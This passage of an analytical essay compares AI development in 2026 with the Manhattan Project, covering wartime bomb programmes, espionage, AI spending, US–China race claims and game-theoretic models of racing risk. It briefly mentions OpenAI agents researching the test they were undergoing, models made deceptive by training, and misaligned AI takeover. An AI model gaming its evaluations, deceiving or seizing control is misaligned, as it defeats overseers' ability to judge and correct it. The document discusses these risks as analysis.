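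AI companies can dispute how the state uses their products, while the companies that help make American warheads have no such say. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to The Next Web, a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

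Gibbons sees a similarity here as well as a difference, since a US president can also order a nuclear launch alone. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed laws to require more than one person's consent before the country uses nuclear weapons first. Some other nuclear states already divide the decision among more than one person. Gibbons thinks the comparison is helpful because it draws attention to the danger of leaving so much to one person.

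An executive's decision to release an AI system is easier to share than a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons. A president who believes that missiles are on their way may have only minutes, and getting a second signature could take too long. A company usually prepares a release for weeks, so if it waited for an outside body to agree, it would lose some money and perhaps its lead, but nobody would be left defenceless. The president is also elected, while an executive answers mainly to a board and investors, who may gain from a quick release. The argument for a second decision-maker is therefore at least as strong for AI, even though the harm is less direct.

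Private companies lead AI development, which makes the Manhattan Project a poor description of the present race. It also complicates treaties, because a state can promise only what it can make its companies do. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, conclude that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. But nuclear regulators already deal with private ownership. Companies own most American power reactors and need a federal licence to run them. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which holds states responsible for what their companies do in space. Private companies are also easier to sue than armies, and participants at the roundtable recommended using existing corporate and tort law.

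### No Hiroshima so far

On 6 August 1945 the world learned in a single day that atomic bombs existed and what they did to a city. Panda warns that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". It might improve step by step while companies and armies adopt it, spreading as electricity, aviation and computer networks did. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* asks whether superintelligence would be as profound a turning point as the first bomb test. Even if it were, outsiders might not notice at once, because a laboratory could reach superintelligence without a visible event like an explosion.

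Klyman and Piliero write that nuclear governance was a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and hope that policymakers will regulate AI without needing a similar catastrophe. People have started to plan for such a catastrophe. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a large cyber, biological or chemical attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions.

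AI has not yet caused a disaster like Hiroshima. That is weak evidence about how lethal it could be, but it makes agreement on control harder, because voters and ministers rarely accept large sacrifices to prevent something they have never seen. Even Hiroshima did not lead quickly to agreement. The Baruch Plan failed the following year, and the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons was not ready for signature until 1968. The bombing also showed other governments what the weapon could do, and within two weeks Stalin had set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb.

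People see every day what AI can do for them, while its worst dangers remain forecasts. This encourages a race more than conditions in late 1945 did, when anyone who wanted the bomb had also seen the destruction it could cause.

A field can restrain itself without a catastrophe, though. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although no such experiment had hurt anybody. Most laboratories complied until scientists had agreed on safety rules. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable mentioned biologists' debates over restraint as a suggestive example for AI. The biologists had an easier task, since they were a fairly small academic community and the biotechnology industry barely existed. AI companies would give up income from products people already use.

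Waiting for a disaster like Hiroshima before acting would be an especially bad plan for the takeover scenario. Governments might still be able to respond to a terrible epidemic that someone started with AI's help, as the rest of the world could after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A takeover by misaligned AI might leave nobody able to learn from it.

### Electricity and biotechnology

Klyman and Piliero mention University of Cambridge researchers who counted 55 possible analogies for AI. People who dislike the nuclear analogy usually compare AI to electricity, and biotechnology has some features of both.

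| | Nuclear weapons | Electricity | Biotechnology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use and profit | None | In almost everything | Large, in medicine and farming | Potentially in almost everything |
| Copying | Needs scarce material and a factory | Needs power stations and wires everywhere | Organisms reproduce; people can send genetic sequences as files | People can send weights as files; needs chips to run |
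| Goals of its own | None | None | None, though organisms evolve | Possible |
| Who leads | States | Companies and public utilities | Companies and universities | Companies |
| A disaster that showed everyone the danger | Hiroshima | None | Natural pandemics, but no agreed laboratory disaster on that scale | None |

Electricity is the best guide to how AI might spread through an economy. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rebuild their workshops around them. Countries that adopt AI quickly might likewise gain more than the country that invents it, which supports Horowitz and Kahn's view of the balance of power. But nobody has feared that a clever amateur with a generator could kill millions of people, so the comparison with electricity does not address the claims about lethality and volatility.

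Biotechnology is more like AI than nuclear weapons are on most of the rows. It is profitable, mostly private and useful to both doctors and terrorists, and some of its products can do harm by copying themselves. It also suggests rules for AI. Klyman and Piliero propose that companies assess the risks of advanced models in secure facilities before release, much as scientists must when their research could make a pathogen more dangerous.

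The record of biological arms control is discouraging, however. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection agency, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after signing it. Anyone who compares AI with biological weapons instead of nuclear ones should therefore expect control to be harder.

Biology is also a poor guide to the balance of power. No state has gained much influence from having biological weapons, whereas the bomb within a few years changed what states could do to one another. Neither the biological nor the nuclear comparison helps much in explaining agency, because a virus can evolve around a vaccine but can't research the test it is undergoing, as OpenAI's agents did.

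## The bomb projects of the 1940s and the AI projects of 2026

Only the Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb during the Second World War, though four other countries tried. Most of the scientists who started the American and British work believed they were racing Germany. They were largely wrong, and the Soviet Union, an ally, learned the most from their work. Both facts matter for AI because American officials now justify a race for AI by pointing to China.

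### Five programmes

The dates and staff numbers in this table come mostly from Ord, whose 2022 study compares all five.

| Programme | Start | Scale | Position in August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Small committee in October 1939; full effort from September 1942 | About 125,000 people at its peak | Had tested one bomb and dropped two |
| Britain (Tube Alloys) | 1940 | Led on theory until 1941; too small to build a bomb in wartime | Its scientists were working inside the American project |
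| Germany | April 1939 | Laboratory research, with no industrial programme | Defeated, without a working reactor |
| Soviet Union | 1939; cut back in 1941 and revived in 1943 | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 | Four years from its first test |
| Japan | 1941 | About 100 researchers | Short of uranium and far from a bomb |

Germany began first, with a secret meeting on fission in April 1939. But its physicists measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it would not work in a reactor. That left them dependent on heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen. Most of it came from one plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged repeatedly.

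Britain had the best early theory. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in Birmingham, estimated that a bomb would need a pound or two of uranium-235, far less than the tons given in an earlier published estimate. Their figure was much too low, but it led the government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was practical, and Britain continued the work under the code name Tube Alloys.

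Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, received the MAUD report and filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and the two pressed Washington to act.

Roosevelt proposed a joint effort to Churchill that autumn, while Britain was still ahead, but the British were slow to respond. By early 1943 the Americans had overtaken them and were withholding information. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement, which brought the British scientists into the American project. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent.

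The merger ended soon after the war. In 1946 the US Congress passed a law that stopped most of the sharing, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

### What the Manhattan Project cost

Ord calculates that the American programme spent $1.83 billion between 1939 and August 1945, which is about $30 billion in 2016 dollars or roughly $40 billion at 2026 prices. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), and the total was about 0.75% of one year's GDP. This was affordable for a country at total war, since the total equalled nine days of American war spending.

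About half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point. The total was that high because conditions were bad, and many workers left and had to be replaced. Most built or ran factories. About 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where several plants used different methods to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Another 20% went to Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory most people now associate with the bomb, received 4%.

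Ord warns that these shares understate how much the science mattered. All the scientific work made up only about 8% of the total cost, but no amount of money could have produced many more first-rate physicists by 1945. Many of the project's first-rate physicists were refugees from Hitler.

The government was also slow to commit. It spent about $15 million in the first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

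### The race with Germany

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) looks through Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they knew could be catastrophic. One was fear of the enemy. Frisch and Peierls thought the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would probably kill large numbers of civilians. But Germany might be developing one too, and no shelter could protect large numbers of people from it. They wrote that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon.

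In June 1942, when the Manhattan Project had hardly begun, Germany decided against a crash programme to build a bomb. Its physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the workers and materials for other weapons. German research on reactors continued on a small scale, but the physicists did not try an efficient arrangement of uranium until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops reached them.

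The Allies didn't find this out for more than two years. Ord is surprised at how little they spied on the programme they feared most, especially since they were willing to risk men's lives to sabotage the heavy-water plant. An American team looked for evidence in Italy during the Allied invasion, but the main search began only after D-Day, when the team raced ahead of the troops. In November 1944 it found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

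Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 because he had joined only to deter Germany from using an atomic bomb. Historians know of no other scientist who left the laboratory for reasons of conscience.

Everyone else carried on, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test. The war with Japan continued, and the project itself had become hard to stop. Szilard recalled the politician James Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first been given the full surrender terms and a chance to accept them, but the petition never reached him.

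The race is easier to call a mistake now than it was at the time. In 1939 Germany had just discovered fission, had some of the world's best physicists and had already started a project. Hitler having the only atomic bombs would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a large effort. But this argument was much weaker by 1944, and the Allies had done very little to check whether it still held. Their fear probably brought the bomb forward by years, since few governments would have spent 0.4% of GDP in peacetime on a weapon that might not work.

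Another reason Tallarita finds is that some of the physicists took comfort in thinking the bomb was inevitable. If somebody was bound to build it, they reasoned, there was little point in asking whether they should. Tallarita similarly thinks that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it, for some of the same reasons.

The wartime record supports only part of this. Once physicists knew about fission, the idea of a chain reaction was more or less inevitable, and Fermi, Oppenheimer and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris all thought of it within about a week. But a bomb by 1945 was not inevitable, since four of the five programmes failed to build one during the war, and the fifth spent three years in a committee whose head ignored the most important report he received. Somebody would probably have built the bomb eventually, but the date depended on what particular people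 decided. For AI, the date matters a great deal if safety research needs more time.

The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s its intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and the United States hurried to close the "missile gap". A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. American officials have also underestimated the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected it to need a decade or more to build its first bomb, but it needed four years.

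*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies this history to AI. It recommends that any government running its own AGI project put substantial intelligence resources into finding out how far China has got, because leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race may take risks they would otherwise refuse. Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly good model in early 2025, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. Later analysis suggested that the model's performance could have been predicted from existing trends.

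### What the Soviet spies got

The Soviet Union learned about the bomb very early. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Ord notes that Soviet intelligence had the British results at about the same time as American scientists, and perhaps slightly sooner.

In the spring of 1943 other spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. This was very valuable because Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. Then three spies at Los Alamos, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass, passed on details of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs had come with the British mission, so merging the British and American projects had also brought a Soviet spy into the laboratory.

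Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 typed pages of material on the bomb, according to a postwar Soviet estimate. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one.

Attempts at secrecy sometimes gave information away. Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when well-known names disappeared from the scientific journals. The US government accidentally included a sentence in the Smyth Report about reactor poisoning, in which waste products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials cut it from the next edition, but Soviet readers compared the editions line by line and realised that the missing sentence must be important.

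Ord reports that historians often credit spies with saving the Soviet bomb project one to two years. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors. He estimates that ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If AI secrets leak at a similar rate, a company can't plan to build a very powerful system first and then use its lead to make the system safe, because rivals would be close behind. Ord concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside other AI research.

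One objection is that only the Soviet Union managed this, and that secrecy worked fairly well against the enemy. The Soviet spies were mostly volunteers who believed in communism and were helping a country that was then an ally. Germany and Japan apparently learned very little, and German physicists never discovered their mistake about graphite, although Soviet scientists had published the correct result in an American journal.

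Ord accepts much of this objection but still expects spying to be effective. AI companies look easier to spy on than Los Alamos was, because their staff live in ordinary cities, use the internet and move to competitors.

The most valuable secret of the early 1940s was that a bomb was possible, since governments were reluctant to pay for something that might never work. AI companies can't keep that kind of secret for long, because as soon as one of them sells a model that can do something new, every competitor knows it can be done.

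### Who is building advanced AI in 2026

A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it came out before ChatGPT and the giant data centres. At that time, a small team with an unusual theory could reasonably call itself an AGI project, but few of those teams could afford to train a leading model today.

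The strongest public models in late 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta is trying to catch up with them, and SpaceX owns the largest AI data centre in operation. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts America's three "frontier champions" with dozens of Chinese developers that take turns near the front. The best-known of these developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Tencent.

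The leading AI companies are close together. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The gap is bigger after the first few companies. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores Fable 5.2 at 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of general ability, though Meta also has a stronger version.

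These scores compare only released models. The leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so a company's real position may differ from its public one.

Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) reports estimates that the best Chinese models are three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap is closing. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. A gap of a few months is within the range of the leaks Ord describes, but Chinese companies could have come this close without espionage, because they have excellent researchers and can read published papers and study American products.

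An essay from the Lowy Institute argues that if an American company reached superintelligence, Chinese companies would probably follow soon after. The United States would then have a monopoly only if its advantage was immediately decisive. A three-month lead could still be decisive if AI were improving itself very fast, but the argument seems right if progress stays close to its present speed.

No government leads in building these systems. The Trump administration compared its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, with the Manhattan Project, but the mission is a large programme for using AI in science, not a state laboratory trying to build AGI before anyone else. The Department of Energy is responsible for combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, is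 a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

China's government has more influence over its companies, but it also relies on them to build the models. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes how the country's latest five-year plan centralises control over where companies build data centres.

### Money and chips

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, about eighteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project. That is more than 2% of American GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project at its peak.

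This comparison overstates spending on AGI. Capital spending includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and many of the AI chips will be used to answer customers' questions rather than train new models. However, the total leaves out salaries and most of what other companies spend. Comparing each company's training and research costs would be fairer, but companies publish little about them.

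Both the bomb projects and the AI projects have spent much of their money on construction. The Manhattan Project spent about two thirds of its budget on building its plants. But Oak Ridge's uranium plants had one customer and one main purpose, whereas a company that fails to build AGI can rent out its data centres. This makes it easier to raise money for AI, even from investors who don't believe in superintelligence.

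The historian Adam Tooze thinks the Manhattan Project is a bad comparison for AI mainly because the money comes from a different source. His October column for the Financial Times, *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), describes the wartime programme as a model of state-run industrial policy (Tooze, 2026). AI grew out of private companies' search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. The leading figures are therefore businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest, rather than scientists, soldiers and officials.

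Tooze also objects that the comparison is too comforting. People remember Los Alamos as a place where brilliant scientists struggled with their consciences while helping to defeat fascism. The first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, so the kind of danger people in Silicon Valley discuss appeared only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

The wartime project used private companies too, but on very different terms. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Today's companies expect enormous profits, and some are taking considerable risks to get them. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than they took in.

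Tooze is persuasive about who pays and who decides, but the US government is more involved than this contrast suggests. It limits chip exports, buys AI for its armed forces and has punished Anthropic over the terms of a contract. Because American AI companies rely on private investors, a fall in the markets could also slow them all at once, a constraint Groves didn't face on the Manhattan Project.

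China has much less computing power than the United States. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

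Comparing two sites can't show each country's total, because a country could spread its chips over many smaller data centres. Chinese developers have also come within months of the leaders despite the chip shortage. That fits Kaplan's account that the final training of most Claude models in 2026 takes fairly little compute. But a shortage makes it harder to run experiments and serve many customers, and it would matter more if AI agents did most of the research, since each agent needs chips.

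### What the projects share

Groves could move people and money between sites, compare results and order a plant to change its methods. Nobody has that authority over the AI companies. They have signed some voluntary agreements on safety, but each decides for itself what to train and when to release it.

In other ways the AI projects are more closely connected than the wartime programmes were. They build on the same published research, and their employees move from one to another. They also share investors and suppliers. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, a direct competitor. Most use chips made by a single Taiwanese company, TSMC. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so American companies can study and use them.

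The companies keep secret their best weights, training data and newest methods, and much of what they know about their models' faults. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are one example. Commercial secrecy can hide a danger from the people who most need to know about it. If one company finds that a training method makes models deceptive, its rivals may keep using that method. But during the war, the Americans told the British about their mistake over graphite because by then they were working together.

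### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Chinese companies are competing with American ones to make better models. That does not establish that China is in a race to superintelligence, which would require at least two sides trying to get there first.

One side, the United States, has openly declared that it is in a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the US government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Altman and Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. According to The Wire China, the Biden administration reportedly already wanted a lead over China in AGI, and restricted exports of advanced chips partly for that reason.

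Even so, Washington hasn't always behaved as if it were in a desperate race. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened those restrictions and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Groves is very unlikely to have allowed similar sales of uranium to Germany during the Manhattan Project.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the race story. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that it "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In his Wire China article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that US companies are racing, while China pursues long-term development goals.

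Several other writers agree about China's priorities. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a government intent on getting AI into every level of the economy in forms it can monitor and steer. Osaji emphasises cheap, open-weight models that other countries will adopt. If these accounts are right, China wants to be the world's main supplier of useful AI and doesn't need the most powerful model to achieve that.

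American companies, however, have had commercial reasons to describe AI development as a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. By 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, technology companies were citing Chinese competition to argue against regulation. OpenAI has since cited it to argue against copyright restrictions. The companies' interest in the story is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't make the story false. The physicists who warned about a German bomb were wrong even though they had no financial interest in it.

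China's emphasis on cheap, widely used models is also weaker evidence than it appears. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes it partly to limits on what Chinese developers can do. A company that can't buy enough chips will concentrate on cheap models whether or not it wants to build superintelligence. If Huawei's factories caught up, the same companies might behave more like OpenAI.

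*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion might become more cautious, or it might decide that it must have one first.

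Public evidence suggests that China's companies are racing to keep up with the best American models, but that its government isn't running a crash programme to reach superintelligence before the United States. A secret programme is possible, as the Manhattan Project was also secret. But it would be hard to hide, because it would probably need more advanced chips than China seems able to spare, and large data centres are visible from space.

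The journalist Derek Thompson often hears Americans argue that their country can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) observes that many people who make this argument first admit that they aren't experts on China. They have less excuse for not knowing their rival than the physicists of 1940 did, because nobody in London or Chicago could examine a German reactor, whereas anyone can download a leading Chinese model and test it within hours of its release. Such tests show what Chinese companies can do but not what their government intends, which could change. Rendall and colleagues warn that if Beijing comes to believe the American story, it may feel forced to join the race.

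## How rivalry among several projects raises the risk

Several AI projects could be more dangerous than one because there are more chances for something to go wrong, and because each project may take less care when it fears losing. The first effect is easy to calculate, at least with made-up numbers, but it is harder to work out how much care people will take under pressure, and researchers have built several models that reach different conclusions.

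### Counting the chances

Suppose each of n projects has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, and one project's failure has no bearing on another's. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, a single project gives a risk of 5%, two projects give almost 10%, and six give about 26%. Nobody has measured p for any AI company, so the 5% is only an illustration.

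AI projects aren't fully independent, though, because they use similar training methods and data. If the whole 5% risk came from a flaw in those methods that made every advanced AI misaligned, the total risk would stay at 5% however many projects there were. If there were instead a 4% chance of a shared flaw, and separate mistakes brought each project's risk up to 5%, the total risk for six projects would be about 10%. But a shared flaw would also make every project fail together, leaving no sound AI to help with the consequences.

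The number of projects also has no direct effect on the total risk if only the first to finish matters, for example because the first superintelligence could prevent anyone from building another. The total risk is then the winner's risk, which is 5% whether there are six projects or one. It rises only if the race makes the winner less careful. If hurrying tripled the winner's risk, the total would be 15%.

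The right calculation depends on the catastrophe. The version in which only the first project to finish matters fits a sudden AI takeover. The formula for independent risks is better for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because one careless release is enough, even from a company that isn't in the lead.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having several actors can also raise the risk when they mean well and are not competing. For example, four companies might each be able to publish the weights of a powerful model. All four want what is best for the world, but publishing would do harm, with a value of −1 on some scale. They estimate the value at −2.0, −1.3, −0.8 and +0.3, which averages to −0.95, close to the true value. The three companies with negative estimates keep their weights private, but the fourth publishes and causes the harm.

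Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one company acting alone would wrongly see a benefit in publishing about 16% of the time. With four companies, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of actors.

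In one of their examples, the few governments that knew how the hydrogen bomb worked had all kept the mechanism secret. In the late 1970s staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. They also point out that the curse works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent. A treaty that every signatory must ratify can fail because the government most pessimistic about it refuses.

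Actors can lower the risk by requiring stronger evidence before they act alone. Suppose that harmful and beneficial initiatives are equally common, and that their true values vary about as much as the errors in estimating them. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above about 1, instead of above 0. In the example, this would cut the chance of a harmful release from 50% to about 9%. It would also block some beneficial initiatives: one with a true value of +1 would go ahead about 94% of the time, instead of almost always.

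*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people often mistakenly think the curse afflicts anybody who can act alone. An actor who allows for the curse, as in the calculation above, largely escapes it. Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. This criticism is reasonable for reversible actions, because trying them is a good way to find out who was right. It is much weaker for publishing a model's weights, which nobody can undo.

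AI companies differ from the actors in this model in two important ways. They make money from releasing their AI systems, so they probably err towards optimism, which makes the curse worse. They also read the same research and run similar tests, so their estimates are likely to err in the same direction, and four companies may behave more like two independent ones.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that deliberately take risks to win, which nobody does in the models discussed so far.

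In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 4, the gap in capability between two teams can be up to four times the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

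A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium in three settings that differ in what the teams know. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

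*No information.* Here the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

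s = μ/(en)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. If μ is at least en, cutting corners doesn't pay and every team chooses complete safety.

*Private information.* Each team knows only its own capability, x. The same kind of reasoning gives

s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford precautions, while weak teams gamble.

When information is public, every team knows every other team's capability, and the most capable team always wins. If its lead over the second team is Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again capped at 1. This is the highest level it can choose without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake it by lowering its own safety.

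The formulas in the paper give the following risks of disaster for two and for five teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
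| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

The direction in which these percentages move matters, but the percentages themselves aren't forecasts, because nobody knows what values of e and μ would describe real companies.

More teams usually mean more risk. With public information, this is because the lead shrinks. When μ is 1, the average gap between the top two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. But more teams make no difference when teams lack information and skill matters so much that nobody cuts corners. With private information, more teams can reduce the risk, as they do very slightly in the last two rows. If μ were 8, the risk would be about 1.2% with two teams and 0.1% with five, because only weak teams cut corners when capabilities are private, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

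Lower enmity between teams never raises the risk and usually reduces it a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

The paper reports the surprising result that teams with no information about capabilities are always at least as safe as teams with some, because they can't tell when cutting corners would make the difference. Making capabilities public rather than private is more dangerous when skill matters a lot, but safer when both enmity and the importance of skill are low. These results about information are the paper's least robust, because the model gives victory to the leader however small the lead. If a small lead only made victory somewhat more likely, public information could be safer in more cases, since teams that turned out to be far apart would relax.

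The leading AI companies of late 2026 seem closest to the model's public setting, since they can test one another's released systems. They are also close in capability, and in the model that combination raises the risk. But a company that overestimates a rival's unreleased system may cut corners for no reason.

These results depend mainly on the assumptions that precautions always slow a team down and that only the winner can cause a disaster. If precautions sometimes helped a team to win, competition could make AI safer. If losing teams could also cause disasters, the independent risks described at the start of this section would add to those in the table.

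### Safety research that encourages risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that making AI safer might not make a race less dangerous. In its model, two states decide whether to deploy a powerful technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the riskiest versions are so dangerous that neither state uses them, a state may start deploying them once research makes them somewhat safer, an effect economists call risk compensation.

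Suppose a government can deploy a very capable system with a 30% chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 5% chance. It chooses the weaker system because 30% is too high. Researchers then find a way to halve the risk of the more capable system. If the government considers 15% acceptable and switches, the research has tripled the danger. If the researchers had reduced the risk to 2% instead, everyone would have been better off. Safety research can increase the danger in this way only if danger was holding the rivals back. If they would have deployed the most capable system anyway, the research reduces the danger.

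Stafford and colleagues also ask whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. It is if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind has little chance, because that state then doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But a state slightly behind a bitter enemy may gamble on an unsafe system, and the danger then falls if it catches up. Export controls that leave China far behind might therefore reduce the risk, while controls that leave it slightly behind and angrier could increase it.

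### Does racing pay if the other side stops?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If that is right, an agreement to stop is very fragile, because each side would gain by breaking it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this game is the wrong model for a race to superintelligence. It accepts two premises from people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are well informed and care above all about their survival. It argues that these premises make racing extremely dangerous. A technology that could overpower every army would give rivals a reason to attack before anyone finished it. Losing control of it would be fatal. Even if the government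 kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over Congress, the courts and everyone else in their country.
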